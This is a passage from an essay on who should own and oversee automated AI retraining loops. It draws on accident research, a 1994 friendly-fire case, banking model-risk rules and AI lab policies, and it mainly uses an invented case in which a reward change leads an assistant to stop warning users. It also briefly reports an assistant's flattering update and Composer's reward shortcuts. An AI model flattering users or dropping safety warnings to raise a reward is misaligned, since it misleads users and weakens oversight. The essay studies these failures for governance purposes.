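I find Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's analysis more useful for assigning an owner because it divides the responsibility gap into four. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to one another what they did and why. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. In an active responsibility gap, people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

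In the invented company, there is only a little blame to assign. It is harder to get an explanation, because each of the four people can account for their own part, but none can say why the warnings vanished until somebody puts the parts together. If the customer were a city's welfare office, residents would be asking officials who knew even less. The gap in active responsibility opened before the first update, when the product manager assumed that safety was the gate author's job and the gate author assumed that odd behaviour was the job of whoever designed the reward. An organisation can close this gap just by deciding whose duty it is. The gap also has little to do with machine learning, since, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe, large bureaucracies produced responsibility gaps long before machine learning existed.

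### Whether starting the loop was the wrong

A blunter reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to run a machine they could not predict. He anticipates this reply and sets it aside, writing that an elevator's maker might answer for selling it without proper notice of the dangers, but that this is "a different point". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the reply more weight. They hold that if a car company's manager puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, others can legitimately blame that manager for resulting harm. They find it more controversial to blame developers, who have less power over the decision. In the coding company, the blame would fall mainly on the product manager.

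For the leak, the charge is a good one, because the manager launched the loop without asking what the reward discouraged.

The case for blame is much weaker when no one could have foreseen that kind of harm. Before 2025, for example, no one could have foreseen that training a model on insecure code would make it misbehave in unrelated answers. A manager who launched a retraining loop then knew only that something unexpected might happen, which is true of every new drug or bridge. If that were enough for blame, anyone who launched anything would be to blame whenever it went wrong.

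Luck also makes it hard to base blame on the decision to start a retraining loop. If two managers start identical loops with identical care and only one loop becomes harmful, any wrong that lay in starting the loop was committed by both, and both deserve the same criticism. The decision to launch can therefore justify blaming a manager for taking a risk carelessly, but not blaming a careful manager for a harm that nobody could have imagined.

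Even then, some precautions, such as reading complaints and keeping the previous version ready, work without anyone knowing what will go wrong. Suppose a bad update harms ten people a day and the first complaint arrives on the second day. A prepared company would have withdrawn the update by the end of the third day, but this one takes thirty days. No reasonable manager would have prevented the harm to the first 30 people, but the other 270 were harmed because nobody was ready to withdraw the update. All 300 may have a claim to compensation, but the manager is to blame only for the harm to the 270.

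### The company as the responsible party

The customer whose records leaked would probably blame the company and never learn the four people's names. Some philosophers think the company itself really is what should be blamed. Philip Pettit, who has argued with Christian List that organised groups are agents in their own right, described a "problem of no hands". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, summarise it as a case in which a collective agent is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members is.

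For example, suppose the company will start the loop only if its data, reward and gate are all sound, and it asks three of its staff to vote on each part separately.

| | Data sound? | Reward sound? | Gate sound? | Would start the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data lead | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reward designer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gate author | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority on each part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loop starts |

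Each part wins by two votes to one, so the loop starts even though all three voters believe it shouldn't. The judgement that the loop was ready is therefore the company's, and no individual in the company holds it.

Braham and van Hees think philosophers conclude too quickly from such cases that no individual is responsible. They seem to be right in this example, because someone chose a procedure in which nobody voted on the real question, and each voter had a serious doubt they could have raised before the launch.

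Thompson grants that blaming the organisation spares individuals who could not have prevented the harm, and that the organisation is best able to pay compensation and make reforms. He objects to blaming only the organisation, because its members bear the consequences anyway and individual officials have to carry out the reforms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* adds that blaming a group for what a few members did may be unjust to the rest. If the company pays for the leak by dismissing its support staff, people who never worked on the retraining loop lose their jobs. The company should still pay the customer, but a particular person has to notice that warnings are disappearing and stop the updates.

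### The nearest person

Carelessly choosing who must answer for an automated system risks blaming someone who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this can happen when such a system fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

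One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down, and workers had instructions to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the blame concentrated on them while the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped their choices received less attention.

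She sees the same risk for the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to watch the self-driving system and take over in an emergency.

A retraining loop has no operator, so no one is obviously closest to a failure until the company names an owner. Naming one can therefore create a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for harm they had little power to prevent. Suppose that after the leak the company names the gate author "loop owner" and changes nothing else. She can tighten a test, but she needs the product manager's consent to stop the loop. Her dashboard shows test results but not customer complaints. Updates go out day and night, and she still has her old job to do. When the loop next causes harm, the company can point to her as the person who was supposed to prevent it, and outsiders may stop asking who denied her the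 means.

### When it is fair to name an owner

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a condition called tracing, which helps distinguish an owner from a scapegoat. At least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can and cannot do. That person must also know that others may hold them to account for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role. Tracing and Thompson's two excuses together give an organisation four conditions to check before it starts a retraining loop.

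The owner needs the authority to stop the loop and restore an earlier version without asking permission, even when stopping costs money. An owner without that authority could fairly say they had no choice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets a similar requirement for AI systems that write, defend and test software, where people must hold the last-resort power to halt because every check inside such a loop may be compromised. A simple test is to ask the owner to stop the loop on an ordinary working day and see whether anyone can overrule them.

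The owner also needs access to the evidence, because otherwise they could reasonably plead ignorance. In the example, this means the reward formula, a description of whose data the company excludes, a list of what the gate does not test, and customers' complaints. Someone checking the arrangement could ask the owner how often the assistant warned users last week and how often it did so at launch. If the owner has no way to find out, the company has not given them the evidence they need for the role.

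The owner cannot use evidence without the time and skill to interpret it. They do not have to review every update, but they need hours set aside to follow trends and enough technical understanding to see that a penalty for dismissed messages also penalises warnings. A chief executive has plenty of authority but usually lacks the time and technical understanding.

Finally, the owner must have accepted the role before the loop started, knowing what it involved and free to refuse it. If the company names an owner only after an incident, it is blaming that person for failing in a duty they never had. An owner who accepts the role takes on the duty to watch the loop and to act, but accepting it does not make them at fault for a kind of harm that no one could have foreseen.

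None of the four people in the example would qualify as things stood. The data lead and the reward designer each controlled one input, and the gate author could block an update only through a test she had already thought to write. The product manager came closest because he could stop the loop, but he lacked the evidence and perhaps the skill. The company could have supplied both by giving him reports and an engineer to work for him. Or it could have given the gate author the power to stop the loop and relieved her of other work.

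When a condition is missing, part of the responsibility moves to whoever could have supplied it. If the gate author asks for the power to stop the loop and an executive refuses, the executive should answer for the harm the gate author could have prevented with that power.

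## What accident research says about where authority should sit

An owner with the authority to stop a retraining loop will sometimes be unavailable or miss a problem, so the organisation has to decide who else may stop the loop and who may restart it. Researchers who study accidents in power stations, aircraft and warships have argued for decades about whether such decisions belong with the people at the controls or with their superiors. Much of the argument is between proponents of normal accident theory, who hold that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, and high-reliability researchers, who try to explain how some organisations do dangerous work with very few accidents.

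### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the first theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the Three Mile Island meltdown. He argued that when a system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one before anyone grasps what is happening. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that events follow one another too closely for people to step in. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

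Perrow placed whole industries on a grid, and each position on it has a consequence for authority.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly predictable interactions** | Most manufacturing: central or local control will do | Dams: central control |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities: local discretion | Nuclear plants: both at once |

In a complex system, the people closest to a problem need freedom to investigate and try things, because no manual describes what they are seeing. In a tightly coupled system, everybody has to carry out a rehearsed response immediately, and one person improvising can make matters worse. Perrow thought that a nuclear plant needs both arrangements and that no organisation can fully provide both.

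A retraining loop is complex by almost any reading of these terms. In the invented company, the data lead excluded business customers and the reward designer added a penalty for dismissed messages. These decisions combined inside the model's weights, where neither person could see it happen.

The pipeline's coupling is harder to judge. Within a round, it passes data to training and new weights to the release gate without a pause. After release, users' reactions to an update help to train the next one, so a fault in one update can carry over into later ones. If complaints take three days to form a pattern, a loop that releases every five hours will have released 14 more updates by then, while a weekly loop will have released at most one.

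But pausing a retraining loop is usually safer than shutting down a reactor. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the operators shut the reactor down, whereas a coding assistant can usually stay on yesterday's version for a week without harming anyone. The loop's tight coupling comes mainly from a schedule that managers chose, partly to keep training data fresh. As companies run them now, fast loops belong with the nuclear plants on Perrow's grid, but an owner could move one towards the universities by slowing it down.

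*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises a similar argument by Maas (2018) that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex, opaque and fast, and because their developers compete with one another and have aims besides safety. The suggested remedies include more interpretable models and limits on autonomy and speed. For a retraining loop, speed is by far the easiest of these to change, because an engineer can edit a release schedule in an afternoon, while making a large model interpretable is still an unsolved research problem.

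### Who may stop an aircraft carrier

Perrow's pessimism prompted a group of researchers at Berkeley to study organisations that seemed to contradict it. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy carriers, where aircraft take off and land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live weapons. The researchers had expected a strict chain of command, and one existed on paper, but during flight operations the crew worked as if rank hardly mattered.

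Events on the flight deck can move too fast for anyone to ask a superior, so even the lowest-ranking sailor there has the right and the duty to suspend flight operations at once under the proper circumstances. Officers may criticise the sailor's judgement afterwards, but they do not penalise a mistaken stop, and they often publicly congratulate a sailor who was right.

High-reliability organisations seem to offer an answer to Perrow's dilemma. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes them as centralised and decentralised at the same time. Leaders set policy and culture so that everyone pursues the same goals, but staff make individual decisions locally.

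Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the sailor's authority is narrow, since he can abort a landing but cannot order one. Aborting puts the aircraft into a safe state because there is little other traffic at sea, so he doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. At a busy airport, aborting can be dangerous. Pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

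For a retraining loop, the equivalent of aborting a landing is to pause releases. Any engineer or support worker could safely do this, because users keep the version they already have. If that version is the harmful one, a pause does not help, and users need a rollback to an earlier version, which may lack a fix for some other fault. Like the pilot at the busy airport, whoever orders a rollback needs to know about more than the immediate danger. Restarting the loop or changing its reward requires even more knowledge. It therefore makes sense to let many people pause releases but to reserve rollbacks, restarts and reward changes for the owner and a trained deputy.

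A few needless stops would lose little at the fastest pace Cursor has described, which is one update every five hours. If staff stopped the process by mistake ten times a year and lost one update each time, the company would lose 10 of about 1,750 updates, or 0.6%. A stop could do more harm in other products, such as a fraud detector that has to keep up with new kinds of fraud, so the power to pause might need narrower conditions there.

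### What a loop can copy from a carrier

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed the high-reliability research into five principles. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) explains an early version of these principles and argues that organisations using AI in high-risk work must achieve the same reliability.

Preoccupation with failure means studying every near miss and treating a quiet period as a sign that people have stopped looking hard enough. A retraining loop provides plenty of near misses to study, because each update the gate rejects is one. Reluctance to simplify means looking for more than one explanation of an event. When satisfaction rose during the invented company's trial, the obvious explanation was that the assistant had improved, but it might also have begun to tell people fewer things they did not want to hear. Both habits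 transfer well to automated retraining because they require time and curiosity but no special experience with the technology.

Sensitivity to operations means keeping a small group of people who know what the system is doing and check whether its known inputs explain its behaviour. A company can apply this to automated retraining only as far as its records allow, because the staff running a retraining loop see only what somebody decided to log, whereas a deck crew can look at the deck.

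Commitment to resilience means practising how to handle surprises, and deference to expertise means letting whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. Both require experience, which aircraft carriers give their crews. For each landing, the crew sets four engines that control the cables for stopping the aircraft. That adds up to 600 to 1,000 settings on a busy day, and as many as a dozen people listen for mistakes. By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, and had lost no aircraft to a reported setting error. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation for deployment by two weeks, Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to its crew and equipment rise.

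A retraining loop also repeats the same operation many times a week, but software performs it. The staff might go months without handling a bad update, so they get practice only if someone arranges drills. Their expertise also ages faster than a petty officer's knowledge of the stopping gear, which stays useful for years, because detailed knowledge of how a model behaves may be out of date after a few dozen updates.

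Leveson and colleagues make a related objection to the whole school. They argue that the organisations it studied knew almost everything about their technology, which changed slowly. They note that carriers saw only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. Rochlin and colleagues would dispute part of this, because they think instability helps keep carriers safe. Almost the entire crew turns over every forty months, so most people aboard are teaching or learning, which discourages complacency. But the crew's task stays much the same, whereas engineers who supervise a retraining loop may stay for years while the model keeps changing.

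Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. His example is the South Wales police's face recognition system, which correctly flagged 234 people with outstanding warrants across 15 public events but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. He thinks a police force could cope with this if people checked every alarm, but an officer with a body camera facing an armed suspect could not. By the same standard, a company should not let its retraining loop release updates at night if nobody on duty could respond to an alarm.

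Later work on AI has mostly proposed ways to apply the principles. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested that such theories might someday guide how people delegate to powerful AI systems. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends them for managing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) matches all five to an agent design that combines several model outputs by consensus, and counts the consensus as deference to expertise. I doubt that match, since deferring to an expert sometimes means overruling the majority. More importantly, almost no one has tested whether an AI company with these habits would release fewer harmful updates. Showing that a design makes an agent more accurate does not answer that question, because a company's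 staff differs from an agent's software.

Even the original evidence is narrower than the principles suggest. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the early studies covered parts of larger organisations, such as flight operations on an aircraft carrier, that did not necessarily represent the whole. Researchers also chose organisations for their good records. Without a comparison group, the studies cannot show whether less successful organisations had the same habits.

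### When extra checks do not help

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools' claims against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses, and his conclusions were closer to Perrow's. His doubts about redundancy, the use of backups and duplicate checks, matter most for an ownership scheme. A backup adds parts that can interact, and people who know that somebody else is checking may check less carefully.

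The space shuttle *Challenger* accident shows both problems. The shuttle's booster rockets had a second rubber seal in case the first failed, but the two failed together. According to Leveson and colleagues, confidence in the second seal also contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather. In a retraining loop, the gate author might write fewer tests because the product manager watches the dashboard, and the product manager might watch it less closely because every update has passed the gate.

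Leveson and colleagues still think duplicate checks are useful. Such checks protect against random failures of a part, such as one sailor misreading a dial, but not against design errors. A second reviewer of an update could catch a failed test that the first one overlooked, but even ten reviewers would not discover that the assistant had stopped warning people if they all read a report that didn't cover warnings.

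Leveson and colleagues raise equally serious objections to normal accident theory. Perrow's grid puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. It puts manufacturing among the safest, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have placed some industries partly by their accident records, which would make the theory circular. Leveson and colleagues also argue that engineers choose how tightly a system is coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

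The near misses Sagan describes do not settle the matter either. Researchers have remarked that the same episodes can be read as evidence of how lucky the military was or of how well its defences worked.

They argue that both schools confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but a system can cause harm even when every part is reliable. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because unfolding its legs produced a brief signal that its software registered as a landing, and the software shut off the engines. The legs and the software both met their requirements. The invented company's filter, reward and gate also worked as intended.

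Leveson and colleagues begin instead with constraints that the whole system must respect, such as "the assistant must not delete a security check without warning". Each level of the organisation must help enforce them, and needs accurate feedback to do so. Leveson and colleagues pay particular attention to places where two people's responsibilities meet, because each may believe that the other is acting. The product manager and the gate author each made this mistake about safety. Neither could have enforced the constraint alone, so the remedy requires someone with authority over both jobs.

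*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this approach to AI and argues that many AI safety methods rest on a confusion between making a system safer and making it work better, and so shift responsibility for safety onto front-line developers or users. Its account of accidents fits the missing warnings well. But the systems approach also has little track record inside AI companies. Leveson and colleagues cite applications to NASA, missile defence and surgery, which show that analysts can use the method on complicated organisations but provide no comparison with the results of rival methods.

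### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. By one official's count, investigators identified more than 130 mistakes, but no court convicted anyone. The accident is perhaps the closest historical parallel to harm from a system without an effective owner.

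Leveson, Allen and Storey reconstruct the events in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. After the Gulf War, a coalition protected Kurdish refugees by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. Controllers aboard an AWACS radar plane directed coalition flights. One handled aircraft on their way to the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. A commander on the same plane was there to enforce the rules on when pilots could fire.

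Daily practice had moved away from the written rules. Fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other coalition aircraft entered, but the Black Hawks flew there so often that they had an official exception, and nobody told the fighter pilots about it. One controller was supposed to hand each aircraft over to another at the border. The helicopters usually stayed near the border, so the controllers had stopped handing them over, probably to save effort. As a result, the Black Hawks stayed on a radio frequency that the fighters did not use inside the zone.

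In his book *Friendly Fire*, the Army officer and organisational researcher Scott Snook calls this process practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each adjustment made sense locally and did no visible harm while the helicopters stayed near the border.

That morning the helicopters flew deep into the zone. Mountains hid them from radar, and their symbol disappeared from the controllers' screens. A surveillance officer queried the missing helicopters by placing an arrow on the senior director's screen, but the director did not respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. The radar plane also carried experienced staff to help the new crew with local procedures, but one was on a break in the galley and another was napping. Their absence is a fairly clear example of Sagan's worry about backups.

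The lead F-15 pilot reported an unknown aircraft, and the controllers replied that they had no radar contact there. When he reported it again, a controller could see something at that position but did not say it might be friendly. The pilot flew past and mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq used. The training photographs had shown Black Hawks from the ground and without the extra fuel tanks these carried. He asked his wingman to confirm the identification, and the wingman radioed "tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters, but the leader took it as agreement, and they fired.

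Afterwards, the surveillance crew said they were responsible only for the area south of the zone, while the other controllers thought the crew had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere. The senior director told investigators that no one was responsible for tracking the helicopters.

On paper, however, the task force's commander was ultimately responsible for coordinating the Army's helicopters with the Air Force's fighters, and he believed that this was happening. He had flown in the Black Hawks as a passenger, and the radar plane had seemed to be tracking them. He was also an F-16 pilot who had seen the helicopters' schedules at F-16 briefings, and he assumed that every squadron received them. But the head of the F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get the schedules, and the F-15 pilots did not have them.

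*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, Congress's investigative agency, found that the airborne commander also had the authority to stop the attack, although the Air Force's accident board had quoted testimony that he did not. The pilots were required to report unidentified aircraft to him but did not, and he expected them to ask for guidance.

The military investigated 14 officers. One was court-martialled and acquitted, another received a formal reprimand without a trial, nine received administrative letters, and three faced no action at that stage. Nobody was convicted, but the pilots were at fault for skipping a required report and firing without clear confirmation. Punishing them, though, would not have explained why they thought there were no friendly helicopters in the area.

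A retraining loop can have an owner and a stop button and still cause harm. The commander had the title and the authority, but he judged the operation by the part he happened to see. A product manager who tries the assistant on his own projects is in a similar position if his code or settings differ from his customers'. He needs evidence from the customers most likely to be harmed, and he needs somebody to tell him about problems before he asks.

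Supervision of a retraining loop can drift, just as the model can. Suppose one test in the gate fails ten times for trivial reasons, and engineers get used to overriding it. When the eleventh failure is real, they override that too, although the written procedure still includes a working gate. Before an accident exposes the problem, an owner can discover it only by comparing what engineers do with what the procedure requires.

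### Keeping reports coming

Much of what an owner needs to know will come from colleagues admitting mistakes, and the threat of punishment makes them less willing to admit them. The F-15 pilots' explanations right after the shootdown differed significantly from those they gave a week later, when they faced possible charges. Leveson, Allen and Storey write that the threat of court martial made it impossible to establish exactly why the controllers disagreed about who was tracking what.

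The Air Force had chosen a type of investigation that gathers evidence for lawsuits and discipline. According to GAO, this made more information public than a safety investigation would have. Confidential interviews may produce franker answers, but they leave injured people with less of an explanation. A company can reduce this conflict by having one group find out what happened and publish its findings without naming junior staff, while another group collects its own evidence and decides on any discipline.

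Counting reports is a poor way to judge how safely people work. In a 1996 study of drug errors at two hospitals, Amy Edmondson found that better-led nursing units had more recorded errors, though she had expected fewer. She attributed this to nurses in those units feeling able to discuss mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them. The study was small and could not prove what caused the difference, but the problem with counting reports is general. If one team makes 20 errors and reports 15, and another makes 30 and reports 5, a manager who compares reports will reward the worse team.

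The same would happen to a company that set the owner of its retraining loop a target of few incidents or few stops, because the owner could meet it by discouraging people from raising alarms. Better targets would be a short time between the first sign of a problem and someone's response, and a high share of problems found by staff before customers. The owner could still argue about what counted as a sign, but these targets wouldn't reward people for keeping quiet about problems.

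People will also keep quiet if any mistake can end their career, yet a promise never to punish anyone would protect the careless. Aviation and healthcare have tried to solve this with a "just culture". In David Marx's widely used version, an honest slip calls for support and a better-designed system. At-risk behaviour, where someone takes a shortcut without recognising the danger or because they believe it is justified, calls for coaching and removing whatever encouraged the shortcut. Only reckless behaviour, the conscious disregard of a serious and unjustifiable risk, calls for punishment.

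In the invented company, the reward designer made an honest slip when he forgot that warnings are messages. Engineers who routinely override a troublesome test are engaging in at-risk behaviour. This category is the hardest to handle fairly, because practical drift turns shortcuts into normal practice, and a manager who punishes one person for what everybody does is scapegoating them. An ownership scheme should therefore state in advance which acts count as reckless, which could include disabling the gate in secret, deleting records after an incident, or punishing someone for pausing the loop.

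Staff also need a way to report problems to someone other than the owner, who may have reasons to play them down. A support worker who notices that warnings have disappeared should be able to tell the safety or legal team directly, and that team should tell the worker what it did with the report. Otherwise, people will soon conclude that reporting is a waste of time.

The owner is still accountable, but this changes what they answer for. If an owner promptly investigates a report and misjudges it, they have made an error that the company should learn from. But an owner acts recklessly if they know the warnings have disappeared, understand what could follow and keep the loop running to protect the month's growth figures. The company should punish that even if no customer's records leak.

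## Choosing an owner and defining the role

A company has to choose the owner of a retraining loop carefully, because someone whose bonus depends on monthly growth will find it hard to stop the loop that produces it. The likely candidates are the team that builds and runs the loop, the product manager, someone whose whole job is the model's behaviour, a senior executive, and a committee.

The candidates for owner differ in how much control they have over the loop, how well they understand its reward and release gate, and how much their pay and reputation depend on the metrics it raises. They also differ in whether anyone can reach them outside working hours. A loop that releases every five hours produces about 34 updates a week, and someone who works 40 of the week's 168 hours is at work for only about 8 of them.

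### Five candidates

In a 2006 interview, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, described his company's approach to software as "you build it, you run it". Amazon's developers ran their own programs instead of handing them to a separate operations department, and Vogels argued that this daily contact with customers and faults made the programs better. Retraining loops would probably also benefit from being run by the people who build them. Cursor's engineers knew the reward formula well enough to correct Composer's shortcuts once they saw them. Software teams also usually have an on-call rota, a schedule of who answers alarms outside office hours.

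The team's weakness is its lack of independence. In the invented company, the engineer who added the penalty for dismissed messages would be judging whether his own penalty did harm. Also, if six engineers own the loop together, each can assume that another is watching the warnings, so a company that chooses the team still has to name someone in it.

The product manager can already start and stop the loop, and he hears what customers want. But executives judge him by growth and satisfaction, which the loop is meant to raise. If he stops it, this month's figures show the drop in both but not the leak he prevented. He also depends on engineers to tell him what the reward does, and few companies put product managers on call.

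A dedicated owner of model behaviour would be responsible for understanding how the data, reward and gate combine, a job nobody held in the invented company. This person has only as much control as the company grants, and an owner who can only advise will often be overruled when A/B tests look good. For example, OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that some expert testers had felt the behaviour of its flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its evaluations and A/B tests looked good, and later called this the wrong decision.

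Such a role can lose its independence too. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that OpenAI was moving its model behaviour team, about 14 people, into the larger group that handles training after the initial stage. The move may have given the team more influence over training, but it put the team under the managers whose work it would have to criticise.

A senior executive has the most control but the least detailed knowledge, so if someone called her at night, she would have to call an engineer before deciding anything.

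A committee can bring in lawyers, security staff and people from customer support, which makes it useful for debating a new reward. But it is too slow to respond to alarms, since a committee that meets weekly would find 34 new updates at each meeting. Committees also make it easier for their members to avoid blame. According to the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises Britain's banks and insurers, a parliamentary commission concluded after the 2008 financial crisis that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The commission found that senior bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

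| Candidate | Control | Knowledge | Independence | At three in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that runs the loop | High | High on the mechanism, lower on customers | Low | Yes, through its rota |
| Product manager | High | High on customers, lower on the mechanism | Low | Rarely |
| Dedicated behaviour owner | Whatever the company grants | High | Moderate | Only with deputies |
| Senior executive | Highest | Low | Moderate | Yes, but needs advice |
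| Committee | Slow | Broad | High if outsiders sit on it | No |

These judgements are about typical companies, and a particular product manager may well know more about rewards than the engineers do. The conflict between knowledge and independence is harder to avoid, because people learn how a loop works by working on it, which also gives them a stake in it.

### How banks and the EU divide the job

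Bank regulators have had to decide who answers for the statistical models that banks have used for decades to lend and trade. In April 2026 three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies describe identifying the individuals responsible for key activities throughout a model's life, from development through validation to monitoring, as sound practice. They also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Although OpenAI's testers had the expertise, they evidently lacked the standing to get changes made.

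This guidance would be of little help to a US bank running a loop like Composer's. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it covers a credit-scoring model that retrains every month but not a chatbot that retrains every night. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, announced a plan to ask for information about banks' use of both kinds.

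The UK scheme is stricter about naming who is responsible. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) places responsibility at two levels. It has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A senior manager answers for the whole framework, including the policies, the staffing, the independence of those who check models, and prompt action when the risk grows too large. This manager must be the most senior person responsible for the risks that the bank's models create, and the duty goes into their official statement of responsibilities. Below the senior manager, every model has a documented owner, who must make sure that someone monitors its performance, that it receives the right degree of checking, and that the bank's inventory describes it correctly.

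The senior manager can delegate tasks. But according to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), which responds to comments on the draft, the manager stays accountable for the framework. A bank may also appoint more than one such manager, which risks the kind of confusion over duties that preceded the Black Hawk shootdown.

The British principles also cover models that recalibrate themselves. Some banks had objected that rerunning performance tests automatically would take too much computing for certain models, such as those used in trading. The PRA moved the requirement into its general rule on model changes but kept the substance. It expects banks to guard against a series of small recalibrations that add up to a material change nobody has tested, a risk that Canada's guideline E-23 also addresses. The British definition of a model includes systems with non-numerical output, such as product recommendations,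 so it has no gap for generative AI like the American one. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) show that an April 2026 amendment changed only a paragraph about timing.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the companies that build large language models. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting write, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. A company that makes only a coding assistant might not be among them, but it can adopt the code's division of labour.

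Under the code's model arrangement, a committee of the board oversees how the company manages severe risks. Executives who run research or product development own the risks, and they pass narrower duties to product managers. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and may not also run research or product development. A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, assures the board that the arrangement is adequate. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

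The code therefore gives ownership to the people who control the activity that creates the risk, even though they are the least independent, and gives the independent role to somebody else. The British principles divide the roles between model owners and validators in much the same way, so neither scheme needs one person who is both close to the model and independent of it.

The invented company can copy this on a small scale. The gate author can be the owner, once she has the power and time the role needs. Engineers from the team that runs the loop can be her deputies, because they understand it and are already on call. The chief technology officer appoints her and is accountable for giving her what she needs. A reviewer from the safety team checks her decisions, including the tests she wrote, and a committee can meet monthly to debate changes to the reward. A start-up with eight employees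 could not fill all these posts, but it could name the lead engineer as owner and have one person outside the team, perhaps a founder, review the decisions.

### Named roles at AI labs

Leading AI companies have named people and committees to answer for their models, but mostly for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that Jared Kaplan took in October 2024. Under that month's version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether the company could release a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. xAI's risk management framework of 2025 provides for a "risk owner" for each of several dangers, such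 as cyberattacks.

Some of these arrangements cover changes between named releases. Anthropic's 2024 policy, since revised, called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of further training and similar improvements. At one update every five hours, six months is about 875 updates. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates that produce an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Neither trigger would have caught the missing warnings, because an assistant that stops giving warnings has not become more capable.

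The EU code goes somewhat further. In the European Commission's (2025) glossary, "model" can refer to any relevant version, including one fine-tuned for a particular purpose. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier case for accepting the risks, it must complete a full new assessment before releasing the change. Further training after release is one of the listed examples. A single five-hour update would rarely require this, but a month of them might, and the company has to judge when their combined effect has become material. The requirement concerns risks from the most advanced models, such as threats to public safety, so an assistant that deletes one customer's access check would probably not count.

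Companies have begun to publish descriptions of how they intend their models to behave in everyday use. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as examples, and notes that companies that sign the code commit to supplying such a specification. An owner can judge updates against one. If the specification requires the assistant to warn before deleting a security check, and the assistant stops warning after an update, that is plainly a fault. But somebody still has to compare each week's model with the specification, and none of these published roles clearly gives that job to a named person.

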